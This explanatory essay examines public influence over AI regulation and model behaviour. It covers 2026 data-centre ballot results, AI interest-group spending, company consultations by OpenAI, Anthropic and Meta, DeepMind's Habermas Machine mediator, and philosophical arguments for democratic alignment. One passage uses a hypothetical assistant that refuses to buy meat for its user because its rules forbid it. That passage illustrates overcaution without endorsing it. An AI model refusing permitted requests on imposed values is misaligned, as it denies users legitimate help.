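*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts how Congress twice refused to block state AI laws before President Trump issued an order that opposed them and called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Congress's refusals matched public opinion, but the order went against it. Meanwhile, Congress didn't pass the stronger regulation that most people wanted, and the White House relied on a voluntary accord with AI companies.

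Congress's inaction on state laws is weak evidence that it listened to the public. That inaction matched public opinion, but its inaction on the other question went against it. Gridlock would explain both results, since Congress usually does nothing.

Local governments were more responsive. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), published by Truthout, which campaigns on such issues, reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or pauses on data centres before the November elections. A town council can refuse a planning application without approval from a president or a second chamber, and its members live near the people who are angry about it.

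Governor Greg Abbott of Texas changed course too. In 2025 he said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, although Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an automatic system kept issuing some until an advocacy group noticed. Public opinion had moved while the same man remained in office, so it looks like the decision would have been different if people had wanted something else, though he still lost the election.

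### AI on the ballot

In November 2026, voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of the 41 local contests on the issue. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, which notes that trackers gave different counts. In Alhambra, California, 82 percent voted for a ban.

These votes are much easier to interpret than the elections for Congress, because each was on a single question. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major factor. But a voter can have several major factors. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten wanted their vote to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News,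 *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which people who opposed local data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48 percent to 25. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted her view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but mostly still voted Republican.

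A vote against a data centre also doesn't show how the voter wants AI to behave. When the same researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A developer could satisfy most of these people by building somewhere else, without changing its models.

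Interest groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate relied heavily on industry money. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Public First, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

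NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that voters preferred light regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups competed mostly in the primaries and largely stayed out of contested general elections.

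The most prominent of those primaries was in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, ran for a Democratic seat in Congress. He lost after Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Spending can't fully explain the loss, since his side spent more, but other politicians may still have noticed that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars of opposition.

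Blocking regulation also takes less support than passing it. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, are four short. The president could still veto a bill that passed.

### When companies ask

AI companies have also asked people directly how their models should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design and test ways for the public to help set the rules. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The ten winners recruited their own participants and tried methods ranging from video discussions to AI systems that summarised people's values. OpenAI said from the start that the results wouldn't bind it. It reported no change to any model as a result of the trials, but it did set up a team to continue the work.

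In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some parts of the document and left others alone.

OpenAI wrote the document before it ran the survey, so the agreement isn't evidence that the public influenced the document. The changes are better evidence, although OpenAI decided which ones to make.

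Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from October 2023, went further by training a model on the answers. Anthropic already trained its models to follow a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

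About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group.

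If the participants had wanted something else, that model would have come out differently, so the experiment did track what they wanted. But it was a research model. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about disability, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, though nothing obliged it to. Its staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. The company mentioned feedback from outside experts but no public vote.

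In 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to learn about chatbots, question experts and debate how chatbots should behave. Meta treated the participants' conclusions as advice and didn't promise to follow them.

These exercises can still be useful. A company may discover that it has overlooked people with disabilities, much as the village forest committees overlooked the women who gathered firewood. But even a well-meaning company can stop asking whenever the answers become inconvenient.

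### An AI that drafts agreements

Anthropic's organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system meant to help people with such disagreements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion.

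Small groups of people in Britain considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process had four steps:

1. Each person wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model used these opinions to draft several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick the best ones.
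4. People criticised the leading draft in writing, and the system used their criticisms to produce a new set.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and found the AI's clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. A virtual assembly whose members were representative of the British population produced similar results.

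These effects are modest, and people can agree more without being closer to the right answer. The system didn't check facts or keep people on topic. Participants never talked to each other directly, so they depended on the model to describe what the others thought. If its drafts were slightly biased, the group might not notice. That would matter most if the company that built the mediator had a stake in the question.

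Local governments have since tried related tools with many more people. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for its future and voted on them more than a million times. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results, which would have taken human staff a very long time. It was still up to local leaders what, if anything, to do about the ideas.

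### Better results or more legitimacy?

If a company promised to follow the public's rules, its AI might be better for people, or the rules might only be more legitimate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for each possibility and finds both incomplete.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest one reason public input might give better results: people may know what is good for them better than experts in ethics do. Dewey made a similar point when he said that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible where experts have biases that disadvantage certain groups, but they want evidence that the public's rules would be less biased. They also point out that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

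The other argument for public input relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum add two objections to the familiar ones. First, the theorem could also support relying on a large panel of experts. Second, it assumes that there is a right answer, but many people favour public input because they doubt that anyone knows whether moral questions have right answers.

The case from legitimacy starts with an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user because its rules forbid it. If nobody can prove that eating meat is wrong, the people who wrote the rules seem to be forcing their values on her. Steingrüber and Baum argue that anyone who wants to justify public input on this ground has to show four things:

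- An AI's rules can really coerce the people who use it.
- This coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- Rules chosen by experts couldn't avoid the problem.

Each of these claims is open to doubt. The assistant doesn't coerce its user if she can easily switch to another one or go to the shop herself. A democratic process also needs rules, such as equal votes, and some people may reject those. People who disagree deeply may share too few principles to guide an AI, which is a danger for any method that keeps only the popular ones. And experts could avoid coercing anyone by ensuring that people can always choose among several AIs with different rules.

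Letting people choose between competing AIs works for users, but not for everyone whom an AI affects. If an employer uses an AI to reject job applications, the applicants can't switch to one they prefer, and nor can the neighbours of someone whom an AI helps to make a weapon. Competition would let people live by their own values when the consequences fall mainly on themselves, but somebody has to make a common rule when the consequences fall on others.

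Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public should share the work, with safeguards against any one company or set of rules becoming dominant. For example, the public might identify the considerations that matter in a situation, and experts might add any that the public missed. Steingrüber and Baum leave open who should do which parts. Their proposal resembles Aristotle's division between the people who use a house and those who build it. It also has the same weakness as other kinds of advice unless the public can object when experts overrule it.

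### Opinions without organisation

Some political scientists think these schemes misunderstand how democracy works. A company or government collects opinions from a sample of individuals and combines them, and then the participants disperse. In these critics' view, democratic politics depends on lasting groups such as parties, unions, churches and campaigns. Their members work out what they want partly by acting together, and they learn to compromise because they will have to deal with the same opponents again. They can also make trouble for anyone who ignores them.

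President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate change "without filter". Its 150 randomly chosen members produced 149 proposals in 2019 and 2020. Macron rejected three, and the government weakened many of the others. The members had no organisation that could make him keep his word. Temporary assemblies can still matter when a binding decision follows them. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended that the country legalise abortion, and in 2018 a binding referendum approved the change with 66 percent of the vote, though the assembly itself followed decades of campaigning.

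A better model for AI may be the way Americans changed the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which David Robinson described in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but patients and donors' families won a place in it. The participants argued over how much weight a formula should give to a patient's age and likely years of life. The process took about ten years. Nobody got everything they wanted, but most of the people involved could accept the result. AI companies release new models far more often than once a decade, so a similar group for AI would have to influence the rules repeatedly.

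People a company depends on can get results much faster. After Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group. The public has no comparable leverage over a company that consults it. A company could give the public some by announcing before a consultation which rule the result will decide, and by letting outsiders check that it kept its promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not do this in the exercises described here.
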